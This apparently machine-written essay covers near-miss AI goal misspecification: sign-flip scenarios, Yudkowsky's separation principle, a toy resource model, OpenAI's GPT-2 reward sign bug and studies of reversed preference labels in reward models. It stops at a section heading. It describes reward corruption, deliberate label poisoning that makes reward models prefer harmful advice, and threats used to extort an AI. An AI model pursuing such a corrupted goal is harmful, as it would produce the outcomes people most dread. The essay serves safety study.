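# Keeping an AI's goal away from disastrous near misses of human values: designs and objections

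## What a near-miss goal is and why it could be worse than a complete failure

AI alignment research aims to make AI pursue the goals that its designers intend. Much of its theory describes an AI's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The AI tries to maximize the expected value of this number, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the function counts paperclips, an AI offered either ten paperclips for certain or an even chance of thirty or none will take the gamble, because its expected value is fifteen. Anything the function leaves out does not affect the AI's choice.

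V stands for the function that would correctly describe human values, if there is one. Nobody has written V down, and people may not share a single coherent set of values, so its existence is an assumption that makes the arguments easier to state. A near miss is a goal that is almost V, or almost the goal the designers intended, but differs in a way that makes the result disastrous.

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses "near miss" in its dictionary sense of "something that falls just short of success". In alignment, this means a slight error that causes enormous harm. Accident reports use the term for nearly the opposite, an incident that hurt nobody but would have caused an injury with a slight shift in time or position.

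Tomasik also offers a general test, which compares the result with what would have happened if nobody had tried to specify a goal. His example comes from the 2016 US presidential campaign. John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, received an email, supposedly from Google, warning him about hackers. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, wrote back that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His almost correct reply gave the hackers access to the account, whereas a correct reply would have kept them out and gibberish would have done no harm.

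### Indifference, and goals that refer to people

The standard picture of a complete failure is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as it can and cares about nothing else. It kills people as a side effect of taking the resources they live on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, explains why even a modest goal can lead to it. An AI that wants exactly ten paperclips, and seems to have made them, still gains more by checking the count than by stopping, and it can use any amount of machinery to check.

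The same notes describe an AI that is instructed to make people smile and does so by working directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry. Because people are part of what the AI is trying to produce, it has a reason to keep them in existence and to alter them. It may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its goal does not include doing what they meant.

An AI of this second kind can do worse than kill everyone if some outcomes are worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, defend this premise first for individuals. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated conditions such as dependence on a feeding tube as worse than death. They concede that the patients made these judgements in advance, but add that some people choose euthanasia where it is legal.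 For whole civilisations, they count a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never begins as 0, so a world with more unhappy lives than happy ones has a lower total than an empty world. Moral theories differ on how much suffering a larger amount of happiness can outweigh, but a future containing almost nothing but suffering is worse than extinction under nearly all of them.

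### Tomasik's two cases

In the case Tomasik calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of V, and people tell it to maximise V. An error, such as a stray minus sign in the code, then changes the function to −V. This reverses the AI's ranking of outcomes, so the outcome with the lowest V now ranks highest. The AI still plans as well as before and knows in the same detail what people care about, but it now uses that ability and knowledge to bring about the worst future it can. Tomasik presents SignFlip as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

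He considers his other case, MisconfiguredMinds, perhaps slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's interpretation of "happy minds" is slightly wrong, and it builds brains with abnormalities that cause severe mental illness. By its own measure it is succeeding, so it continues. Gloor (2016) had already described much the same failure in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, calling it "miserable creatures".

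Tomasik expects suffering to be vastly denser in SignFlip than in MisconfiguredMinds. In SignFlip, the AI optimises directly for suffering, so it keeps looking for ways to arrange the same matter that produce more of it. In MisconfiguredMinds, suffering is a by-product of the AI's mistake about what happiness is. The mistake may leave the creatures depressed or anxious, but deeper misery would not raise the AI's score, so the AI has no reason to cause it. Tomasik still finds the prospect of a cosmos full of such minds terrifying.

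A more exact description of human values makes SignFlip worse, because the AI can minimise those values more exactly. If campaigners persuade humanity to care about insects, V will include insects, and an AI that minimises V will torment astronomical numbers of them. MisconfiguredMinds may have a milder version of the same problem. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so Tomasik estimates, crudely by his own admission, that the computing power needed to simulate one person could simulate about 28 cows. On that estimate, anyone who values a cow at more than one twenty-eighth of a person would find a universe of misconfigured cows worse than one of misconfigured people.

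How much harm a reversed goal can do depends on what the goal is about. If a paperclip maximiser became a paperclip minimiser, the universe would lose hardly any paperclips, since most futures contain few of them anyway. But an AI that maximised suffering instead of minimising it could make the future enormously worse. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could be created.

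This does not show that near misses as a class are worse than complete failures, and Tomasik does not claim that they are. An indifferent AI might also cause a great deal of suffering. Gloor suggests, for example, that it might run worker programs that can suffer, or simulate the evolution of life in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. He notes that the AI does not directly optimise for suffering in any of these scenarios, and that a paperclip maximiser may have little room for side activities, since they would use resources that could go towards making paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip would have far more resources to spare.

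Tomasik adds two considerations in favour of the near miss. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to spare its creatures the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate those agonies whenever the results were useful. Many near misses would also distort the human understanding of sentience, so the AI would create fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned one. He has no firm opinion on which outcome is worse overall. He thinks SignFlip and similar but more realistic scenarios might make it the near miss, because they could be so devastating that they would dominate the comparison even at a very low probability. The claim that a near miss is worse than a complete failure therefore depends mainly on that small group of cases.

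Tomasik draws near-miss risk, considered apart from other sources of suffering, as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research increases. With no alignment research, nobody points AI towards human values, so the risk is close to zero. Perfect research would also remove the risk. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the curve's peak the world is on.

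### The separation principle

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the risk of a worse-than-extinction outcome a hyperexistential risk. His principle, separation for short, is that the design of an advanced AI should be far, in design space, from any design that would lead to something worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

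Design space is the set of all AIs that somebody could build. Two designs are near each other if a small change turns one into the other. An AI that maximises V and an AI that maximises −V are close because they differ by a single sign, even though they would produce opposite futures. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this distance, but he asks whether a "simple negative miracle", meaning one piece of very bad luck, would be enough to turn a project's intended design into a hyperexistential one.

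How close a goal is to one that seeks the worst outcomes under V depends mostly on how much information about human values it contains. To find those outcomes, an AI needs a great deal of detail about what people love and dread. If V is written into its goal, the goal already contains that detail, and reversing a single sign would make the AI seek the worst outcomes. A paperclip maximiser may learn the same facts about people, but they aren't part of its goal, and no small change to a count of paperclips would turn it into a goal of bringing about what people dread most.

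Yudkowsky does not ask for the same distance from extinction, because he thinks no useful AI could keep it. He argues that an AI powerful enough to save the world would destroy it if somebody removed its internal limits, and that a great many possible designs close to any such AI would also cause ordinary catastrophes. He compares this to a pocket calculator, where a design that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34. Calculator makers don't worry about that closeness and just try to prevent the errors that would turn one design into the other. He thinks this is plausibly the best approach available for avoiding extinction.

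Worse-than-extinction outcomes are a much smaller target than extinction. Most simple utility functions, if a powerful AI maximised them, would rearrange the universe in ways that kill people but do nothing worse. On this argument, an AI would produce a fate worse than death only if it specifically pursued or identified one of a few regions of very low value among all possible outcomes. Designers who cannot stay far from designs that cause extinction can therefore still stay far from those that cause something worse. Yudkowsky thinks this is worth doing even if the probability is already tiny, because the outcomes are so bad. Designers would still follow the calculator-maker's approach, with distance as protection if it fails. Mistakes in their reasoning will tend to lead them to a neighbouring design, which would be hyperexistential only with further bad luck. Separation is meant to ensure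 that no neighbouring design is hyperexistential.

All this depends on the target being narrow, which Yudkowsky asserts with the proviso "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so". The claim is most convincing for SignFlip, where the AI has to find the minimum of a very complicated function. It does not cover the by-products on Gloor's list, since an AI with no trace of V in its goal could run suffering programs because they work well. It is less clear whether the claim covers MisconfiguredMinds. Few simple goals involve minds, so an AI is unlikely to end up with such a goal by chance. But once a goal does involve minds, there are many ways to get a mind slightly wrong, and the AI could create a bad life without identifying it as bad. Yudkowsky's own examples are a reversed sign and an extortioner who threatens the AI with whatever V ranks lowest. Both involve an agent that seeks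 the minimum of V, and his argument is strongest for such agents.

### How the idea developed

The worry is older than either of these texts. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a LessWrong forum post from May 2012 or earlier, called the surroundings of a friendly AI (FAI, an AI that shares human values) a minefield. It described an AI that loves mankind and puts it down like a sick old dog, and another that cuts people's brains apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of each hemisphere. Some of its examples end in death or in people drugged with bliss, so they are better illustrations of extinction and lost value than of anything worse. One reader objected that people are not intelligent or reliable enough to get so close to a friendly AI, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills them.

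In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, raised two open questions, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He asked how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones in the space of possible minds, and how much extra work it would take to get past them. He expected to find out only by trying to build the systems, not by philosophical reasoning.

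David Althaus explained near misses in a 2014 piece that Tomasik recommends to his readers. In 2016 Gloor made them one of three categories of bad outcome, between AIs that faithfully carry out bad intentions and AIs that nobody controls. He proposed that researchers first solve the problems behind the worst near misses, so that later progress in alignment would be unlikely to end in one of them.

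Yudkowsky's article, on the explanatory website Arbital, was last edited on 5 December 2017. In a paper published in the journal *Informatica* the same month, Sotala and Gloor recommended research on separation, among other topics, and warned that small changes to a recipe for utopia might lead to much more suffering than a goal completely unlike ours. Tomasik's essay is undated, but he quotes Yudkowsky's article and recalls internet comments from 2017 and 2018. He advises people who worry about near misses that they can probably achieve more by promoting research on how to avoid them, including separation, than by pushing the total amount of alignment research up or down.

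## Listing the errors a design has to survive

A designer needs a list of small errors to test whether a design stays far from the worst outcomes. Most of these errors are mistakes in code, data or wording, but a threat from another agent can do similar damage even when the goal contains no mistake. A numerical example makes the results comparable.

### A world of 1,000 units

Suppose that the world contains 1,000 units of resource and that an AI decides how to use them. Under V, a unit is worth +1 if it goes to flourishing lives, 0 if it becomes paperclips and −10 if it goes to torment. If f units go to flourishing and t units go to torment, then

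V = f − 10t

and the remaining units add nothing. The best possible world scores 1,000 and the worst scores −10,000. A paperclip maximiser kills everyone and turns all 1,000 units into paperclips, which gives 0, so any score below 0 is worse than extinction. The figure of −10 is arbitrary. A milder penalty would leave the three uses in the same order, and most of the results depend only on that order.

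When nothing goes wrong, an AI that simply maximises V puts every unit into flourishing and scores 1,000.

### The faults and their mechanisms

A sign error in the whole function turns f − 10t into −f + 10t. The AI then uses every unit for torment, so V falls to −10,000 while the AI's score is +10,000. Computers normally store a number's sign as a single bit, so a cosmic ray that hits one memory cell could in principle cause this. Tomasik, in his Reducing Suffering essay, thinks error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays. He is slightly more worried about human sign errors, having lost minus signs in college physics problems. As a check, he suggests that independent teams could each specify the function.

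Programmers usually build a function out of parts, and an error may affect only one of them. V has a flourishing part, f, and a torment part, −10t. If the flourishing part changes sign, the AI maximises −f − 10t, so it eliminates both flourishing and torment, and V ends at 0. If the torment part changes sign, the AI maximises f + 10t. A unit of torment then adds ten times as much to its score as a unit of flourishing, and V ends at −10,000. Yudkowsky also considers a compound error, in which one part drops out and the sign of the rest then flips. If the flourishing part drops out, the AI maximises 10t and V again ends at −10,000. If the torment part drops out, the AI maximises −f and V ends at 0.

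Errors in training data can reverse an AI's goal without any change to the AI's code. Many systems learn their goals from examples that people have labelled as better or worse, and some keep learning after release. Suppose a database marks the preferred option with a true-or-false flag. A programmer changes the flag so that "true" marks the rejected option, but forgets to update the training program that reads it. From then on, every correct human judgement teaches the system the opposite.

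How soon this affects behaviour depends on how the system weighs old labels against new ones. In the simplest case it averages them all, with each correct label contributing V and each reversed label contributing −V. If q is the reversed share, the system learns

(1 − q)V − qV = (1 − 2q)V

With 30% of the labels reversed, this is 0.4V, and an AI that maximises 0.4V makes the same choices as one that maximises V. It keeps putting all 1,000 units into flourishing until q passes one half, when the multiplier becomes negative and the AI switches to torment. A system that had learned from 10,000 correct labels would keep behaving as intended until more than 10,000 reversed ones had arrived, and its choices would give no earlier warning. If the reversed labels all concern torment, they can reverse the sign of the torment part alone while most labels are still correct.

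Mistaking a loss for a utility has the same result as a sign error. A training program minimises a loss, whereas an agent maximises its utility. Both are single numbers, so a program written for one will run on the other. Suppose one team writes the goal as a loss of 1,000 − V, which is 0 in the best world and 11,000 in the worst, and another team's planner maximises whatever number it receives. Each team has followed its own convention correctly, but the planner brings about the worst world, where V is −10,000.

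*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, contains a slip of this kind. They trained a reward model, a network that scores text as people would, and they give its loss as the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the option that people chose. The usual formula has a minus sign in front. Without it, a program that minimised the loss would push that probability towards zero. Their reward models did learn the right preferences, so the mistake was presumably only in the printed formula.

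An AI's goal can also have the right sign but misdefine a word. In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds case, the AI's test for "happy" accepts minds that are miserable. The AI will prefer them to happy minds if they have even a small advantage by its own measure, such as needing slightly fewer resources to run. A value of −10 stands for torment that an AI produces on purpose, so it seems too low for minds that suffer by accident. If each unit of these minds instead counts as −1, Sotala and Gloor's value for a mostly unhappy life, a world full of them scores −1,000.

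A threat works even if the AI's goal is exactly V. Suppose that another agent controls 100 of the 1,000 units, cares only about paperclips and wants the AI's 900 units as well. Without a threat, the agent makes paperclips and the AI produces 900 units of flourishing. But the agent can threaten to use its 100 units for torment, which would lower V by 1,000. If the AI refuses and the agent carries out the threat, V is 900 − 1,000 = −100. If the AI gives up all 900 units, V is 0, so the AI prefers even total surrender. If the agent could threaten nothing worse than paperclips, the AI would have no reason to give up its units.

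Yudkowsky argues that the most effective threat can be identified from V itself, which makes somebody more likely to bring about the worst outcomes. In the example, an agent with just over one eleventh of the resources can push the total below 0. Surrogate goals are meant to give such threats a harmless target.

The table below shows the results for an AI that simply maximises V. The row for a misdescribed "happy" assumes a value of −1 per unit.

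| Fault | What the AI maximises | Use of the 1,000 units | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f − 10t | 1,000 flourishing | 1,000 |
| Whole function negated | −f + 10t | 1,000 torment | −10,000 |
| Flourishing part negated | −f − 10t | No flourishing, no torment | 0 |
| Torment part negated | f + 10t | 1,000 torment | −10,000 |
| Under half of labels reversed, at random | A positive multiple of V | 1,000 flourishing | 1,000 |
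| Over half of labels reversed, at random | A negative multiple of V | 1,000 torment | −10,000 |
| Loss used as a utility | 1,000 − V | 1,000 torment | −10,000 |
| "Happy" misdescribed | Minds that pass the faulty test | 1,000 miserable minds | −1,000 |
| Threat, and the AI gives in | V | 1,000 paperclips | 0 |
| Threat, and the other agent carries it out | V | 900 flourishing, 100 torment | −100 |

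People disagree about how likely any of these errors is in an advanced AI, but a sign error did reverse the goal of a language model at OpenAI in 2019.

### The GPT-2 sign error

The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had built to predict text. Ziegler and his co-authors were training a version with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a chosen style. In the sentiment task, the model received a short excerpt and wrote 24 more tokens (words or pieces of words). Human labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. About 5,000 such choices were enough to train a reward model, which gives each continuation a score, r. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust GPT-2 towards continuations with high scores.

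On its own, this method tends to produce nonsense. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training examples, and the language model can find strange text that scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues show this in a related task where an automatic sentiment score replaced the labellers. The language model continued one sentence about a woman's love for a man with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

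To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty. Let ρ be the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to a continuation, and π the probability that the model in training gives to it. The training program maximised

R = r − β·log(π/ρ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive for text that the new model is more likely to write than the old one was. Its average over the new model's output is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

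Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), explains that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The averages of the possible combinations show why that mattered:

| Error | What the program maximises | Expected result |
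|---|---|---|
| None | r − β·KL | Natural, cheerful text |
| Penalty flipped | r + β·KL | Gibberish |
| Whole of R flipped | −r + β·KL | Gibberish |
| Penalty flipped inside R, then the whole of R flipped | −r − β·KL | Natural text with the worst possible score |

With a plus sign in front of the KL term, the model is rewarded for moving away from ordinary English. Flipping the sign twice restores the minus sign, so the model is penalized for unnatural text while it is trained toward the lowest scores. In the 1,000-unit example, this corresponds to negating one part of the function and leaving the other intact.

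Ziegler and colleagues also give the exact solution to a problem of this form. The ideal model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β), its original probability ρ multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward r. After the double flip, the factor becomes e^(−r/β). The model keeps what GPT-2 learned about plausible prose but favours text the labellers would reject.

OpenAI told its labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The faulty model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent, a result OpenAI called "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

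The penalty was too weak to rule out a whole subject. In the published sentiment runs, the researchers held the KL divergence at about 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a model writes only one class of text and keeps the original relative probabilities within it, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that class's original probability. A model can therefore stay within 10 nats while writing only a kind of text that the original produced about once in 22,000 attempts. If the faulty run used a similar setting, explicit text could easily have fitted within the limit.

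The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and they noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a run that was going wrong. This would help only if labellers saw samples during training, and in such runs the researchers also kept retraining the reward model on fresh labels. Low ratings for explicit text would then have made the reward model better at identifying what people disliked, which the reversed goal was training the language model to produce.

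*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a partly dramatised video script published under the pen name Writer, describes such a loop. The script suggests that somebody deleted a single minus sign, but this is a guess, since OpenAI never revealed the exact details. According to the script, the researchers fixed the code and trained new models.

The output was "maximally bad" only by the standard of a small reward model that scored text for cheerfulness and offensiveness. GPT-2 could produce text but not act on the world. The role of the penalty carries over to other designs. It was there to prevent gibberish, which would have been the harmless way for this run to fail.

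### Later evidence from reversed labels and rewards

A more recent error affected UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of scored answers from language models. Argilla, which makes a tool for inspecting such data, found a strong mismatch in the overall scores after browsing examples sorted by rating. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and that nobody found the bug until months after release.

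Human preference data also contain many ordinary mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) checked two public datasets by flipping every label that its trained model disagreed with, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Models trained on the flipped labels improved more than models trained on the originals. This shows that the changes did more good than harm overall, but not that every flipped label had been wrong.

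Wu randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels swapped, a small reward model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, it still picked the better answer more than 61% of the time, and its accuracy fell to chance only when half the labels were wrong. This fits the averaging calculation, in which the ranking stays correct until half the labels are reversed. The gap between the scores of good and bad answers shrank much sooner. It halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the small model and 33% for a larger one, so the usual accuracy check doesn't detect most of the damage.

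Clustered errors are worse than random ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins, the small model reversed 40% of its preferences. Swapping the 30% with the widest margins reversed 23%, and swapping half of all labels at random reversed 44%.

People may not notice the swaps either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed them the answer they had rejected, and they did not report the change in 91% of those trials. A labeller would surely have noticed GPT-2's explicit text, but a reversed choice between two bland answers is much harder to spot. An Andon cord might not help in that case, because somebody has to notice the fault before pulling it.

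In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two open reward models already trained on 26 million preference pairs and trained them on 1,000 more, all about medicine or all about finance, with the labels deliberately reversed so that harmful advice was marked as preferred. They then tested the models on seven subjects left out of the extra training, such as law and home safety. Before that training, the model based on Llama, Meta's open language model, never scored the harmful advice higher. Afterwards, it did so in an average of 86% of pairs if the reversed labels were about medicine and 97% if they were about finance. To test whether narrow training alone could cause this, they trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. That copy scored the harmful advice higher in only about 10% of pairs.

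A standard benchmark would hardly have revealed the problem, because the reversed Llama models lost only about 5 points on RewardBench 2 and still scored higher than the untampered version of the other reward model. The reversal was incomplete. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, harmful answers scored higher in only 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

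The last round of training evidently influences a reward model far more than its share of the labels would suggest. Otherwise, 1,000 reversed pairs after 26 million others would have made almost no difference. A reversed database flag could therefore affect a model long before the wrong labels outnumbered the right ones. Puri and Prakash point out that developers routinely download open reward models and use them unchanged, so a reversal in one project could spread to others.

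Training on a wrong reward does not always produce the opposite behaviour. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) covers experiments that rewarded language models for incorrect answers to mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on the MATH-500 benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size gained little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, reports that even random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

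Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, while the Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%. Another is that a technical feature of the training method strengthened the model's existing habits. On either explanation, the model's earlier training mattered more than the faulty reward. The AI in the 1,000-unit example has no earlier habits and does whatever its function ranks highest, so the figure of −10,000 for reversed labels describes the result for a pure maximiser.

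## Leaving the worst outcomes out of the goal

If a sign error made an AI minimise V instead of maximising it, the AI would produce torment, because V ranks torment below everything else. Yudkowsky would make the first advanced systems task AIs, which carry out limited jobs for their operators. Designers would not try to describe human values completely in the goal, and above all they would omit whatever identifies the outcomes people consider worse than death.

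Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI whose orders can each be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources, so that it gains nothing by carrying on. If its operators tell it to paint one car pink, it should paint the car and stop. Bostrom calls this kind of AI a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can ask its operators what they meant, and they only have to describe the job. Describing a safe cure for cancer is hard, but it may be easier than describing everything people value. The article calls this a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The main drawback of a powerful genie is that its operators will be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it.

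Nobody could list every harmful side effect of a job, so Yudkowsky's task AI would avoid side effects in general, except those its operators have approved. Its goal would not need to describe torture, because the AI would avoid torturing people just as it would avoid repainting the house next door, since its operators had approved neither.

### Approved impacts in the 1,000-unit world

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 units already support flourishing lives and the other 400 lie idle, which is worth 0 under V. The operators ask the AI to turn 10 idle units into farmland, which will support 10 more units of flourishing. Let a be the number of these approved units that the AI converts, and u the number of other units it changes. The AI maximises

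U = a − u

When nothing goes wrong, the AI makes the farmland, leaves everything else alone and brings V to 610. An AI that maximised V would have reached 1,000, so the restriction leaves V 390 lower, although the operators can recover some of that with further orders. The table shows how the same kinds of error affect this goal.

| Fault | What the AI maximises | What it does | V |
|---|---|---|---|
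| None | a − u | Makes the farmland only | 610 |
| Whole function negated | −a + u | Changes the 990 other units | 0, if it makes paperclips |
| Side-effect part negated | a + u | Makes the farmland and changes the 990 other units | 0, if it makes paperclips |
| Task part negated | −a − u | Nothing | 600 |
| Task part dropped, rest negated | u | Changes the 990 other units | 0, if it makes paperclips |
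| Side-effect part dropped, rest negated | −a | Leaves the farmland unmade | 600 |

Three of these errors kill everyone (the farmland in the third row is worth nothing without people to feed). Dropping the side-effect part without negating anything is also fatal, since the AI could then use the rest of the world to guard its farmland. Yudkowsky accepts that a useful AI will be close to disasters of this kind. But no part of U distinguishes torment from paperclips, so no combination of dropped parts and reversed signs can make the AI prefer torment.

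The same gap weakens threats. Suppose that the AI also counts changes made by others, and that another agent threatens to use its 100 units for torment. Carrying out the threat would lower U by 100, as making paperclips would, so the agent gains nothing by choosing torment over paperclips.

A ban on torment would be much more dangerous than a list of approved effects. If the AI were designed to maximise a − 10t, a sign error would make it maximise −a + 10t, and it would turn all 1,000 units into torment. Yudkowsky uses the term "shalt-not backfire" for this kind of problem, in which telling the system which outcome to avoid brings its design closer to one that produces it.

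A goal that does not favour torment could still lead to it. The negated task AI scores 990 whether it fills the other units with paperclips or with torment, so its choice depends on something other than the score. It would probably avoid torment, because keeping minds alive in agony takes more work than killing them. The example also exaggerates the chance of torment by making it one of only three uses for a unit. If Yudkowsky is right that such outcomes are a narrow target, torment would in reality be a tiny share of all the ways to rearrange matter.

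The result also depends on how the AI measures side effects. Here u treats every changed unit alike. If designers instead weighted each change by how much people would mind it, say 1 for paperclips and 10 for torment, the negated AI could score 9,900 with torment and only 990 with paperclips. This weighting would bring the worst outcome back into the goal.

In a long exchange in the comments on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky debate whether a cruder measure can work. Christiano sees little hope for an instruction to do no harm unless the AI predicts what the user would call a harm. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could avoid all needless effects and report the large ones it expects, though this would lead to some unnecessary caution and checks. It might make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI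 burrito-making on society. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a sovereign would be much harder to build at over 50%. Christiano also objects that a genie needs people for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. If Christiano is right about harm, a task AI needs some information about what people dislike, and the designer has to decide how detailed that information should be.

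### Why "learn all human values" is a bad early goal

A designer could leave V out of the code and instead instruct the AI to find out what people value and maximise it. Yudkowsky advises against this for an early task AI. The instruction is short, but combined with the facts about people it identifies V, and anything that identifies V also identifies its minimum. After a sign error, the AI would study people just as carefully and then do the opposite of what they want. In the 1,000-unit world it would end at −10,000, the same score as an AI with V written into its code.

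His warning is about values the AI learns in order to pursue. He leaves open whether an AI can safely know the same facts without having them in its goal. He also allows that a task AI might safely learn from examples people have labelled, as long as the labels leave out the dangerous distinctions.

### One label for death and everything worse

Under Yudkowsky's rule, labellers mark death and every fate worse than death with the same "bad" label. They also put all bad fates better than death into a single class, which the AI should notice and describe to its operators. The table applies the rule to six possible worlds.

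| World | V | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flourishing | 1,000 | Acceptable |
| 600 flourishing, 400 idle | 600 | Acceptable |
| 600 flourishing, 390 idle, 10 torment | 500 | Report |
| 1,000 paperclips | 0 | Bad |
| 900 paperclips, 100 torment | −1,000 | Bad |
| 1,000 torment | −10,000 | Bad |

Suppose first that the labellers give the AI the exact values in the middle column, and that it knows the score is a weighted sum of flourishing and torment. The AI can then recover V from the first and last rows alone. If 1,000 units of flourishing are worth 1,000, each unit counts +1, and if 1,000 units of torment are worth −10,000, each unit counts −10. An AI that minimised this score would choose the last row.

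Now suppose the AI is given only the labels, which count as 2 for "acceptable", 1 for "report" and 0 for "bad". The rule in effect sets a minimum score of 0 for whatever function the AI learns. If a sign error makes the AI seek the lowest score, the last three rows tie at 0, so it has no reason to prefer a world of torment to a world of paperclips.

The AI can still infer from the labels how bad the worst outcomes are. The second and third rows differ only by 10 units of torment, and the third has a lower label. An AI that had seen only the first four rows could conclude that each unit of torment lowers the score by 0.1 points. Extending that trend, it would score a world of 1,000 units of torment at −100, far below the paperclip world, and a sign error would again lead it to create the world of torment. The last two rows correct the mistake by showing that the score stops falling. The training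 data therefore has to include some of the worst cases, with the same label as death, rather than leave them all out.

Trained networks also rarely produce exact ties. A network might assign a 99% probability to the paperclip world being bad and 99.99% to the world of torment, if only because torment resembles more of the training examples labeled bad. An AI that looked for the outcome with the highest probability of being bad would choose torment. Yudkowsky acknowledges that with bad luck the system might identify V anyway, but he thinks the shared label would still move the design substantially further from the worst outcomes.

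The GPT-2 accident shows how a finer distinction between bad outputs can do harm when a goal is reversed. If OpenAI's labellers had rated explicit text no lower than ordinary gloomy prose, the model with the reversed goal would have been less likely to produce explicit text.

### Objections to a scale that stops at death

One reader of Yudkowsky's article doubts that an AI can learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, because value is mostly relative. To find out whether somebody values eating a cheeseburger, the AI has to compare eating it with not eating it, and to find out whether they value being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. The reader asks whether the AI is supposed to never produce information about what people disvalue, or to produce it but not store it.

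The reader is right that learning values means making comparisons, but the AI doesn't need all of them. It can learn that 600 units of flourishing are better than none without learning how an empty world compares with one full of torment. But comparisons generalise. An AI that has learned that people prefer a mild headache to a severe one can predict fairly well how they would rank something far more painful, which is the same leak as the 0.1 points per unit of torment. The objection is therefore stronger against an AI that learns values in order to pursue them than against the pure version of the task AI, which learns which effects its operators have approved and leaves everything else alone.

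Another reader points out that such an AI will have no preference if the only options are extinction and something worse, whereas an AI that maximises V would choose extinction. The reader adds that how much this matters depends on how likely such a forced choice is. Suppose a sign error has probability p, and a forced choice between 1,000 paperclips and 1,000 units of torment has probability r. With the sign error, a V-maximiser does 10,000 worse than extinction. In the forced choice, an AI that picks at random does 5,000 worse on average. If the two designs are otherwise the same, omitting the worst outcomes is safer whenever p is more than half of r.

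Gambles make the omission more expensive. Suppose that one option is certain extinction and the other is a 1% chance of 1,000 units of flourishing and a 99% chance of 1,000 units of torment. Under the labels, extinction scores 0 and the gamble scores 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the AI takes the gamble. Its expected value under V is

0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10,000 = −9,890

Here the AI is no longer indifferent but prefers the option that people would dread, because its goal counts the small chance of a good outcome but not the likely horror. If forced choices usually look like this, p has to be about as large as r before leaving the worst outcomes out of the goal is worthwhile. A task AI could refer the choice to its operators, but only if they are alive and there is time.

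The same reader applies the point to individuals. If somebody is severely ill and begs for death, the AI will refuse, because there is always some chance that the patient will enjoy life again. On a scale where nothing is worse than death, that chance outweighs any amount of suffering in the meantime. Most of the hospital patients in the survey that Sotala and Gloor cite rated some conditions as worse than death, so such a scale conflicts with what people want.

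The operators could approve individual cases, such as authorising the AI to help one named patient die at the patient's request, without ranking illnesses against death in general. A standing rule would have to describe the conditions that justify such help, which would put a small part of that ranking back into the goal. For an early system, it seems reasonable to leave these decisions to doctors and patients.

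### Deference in place of values

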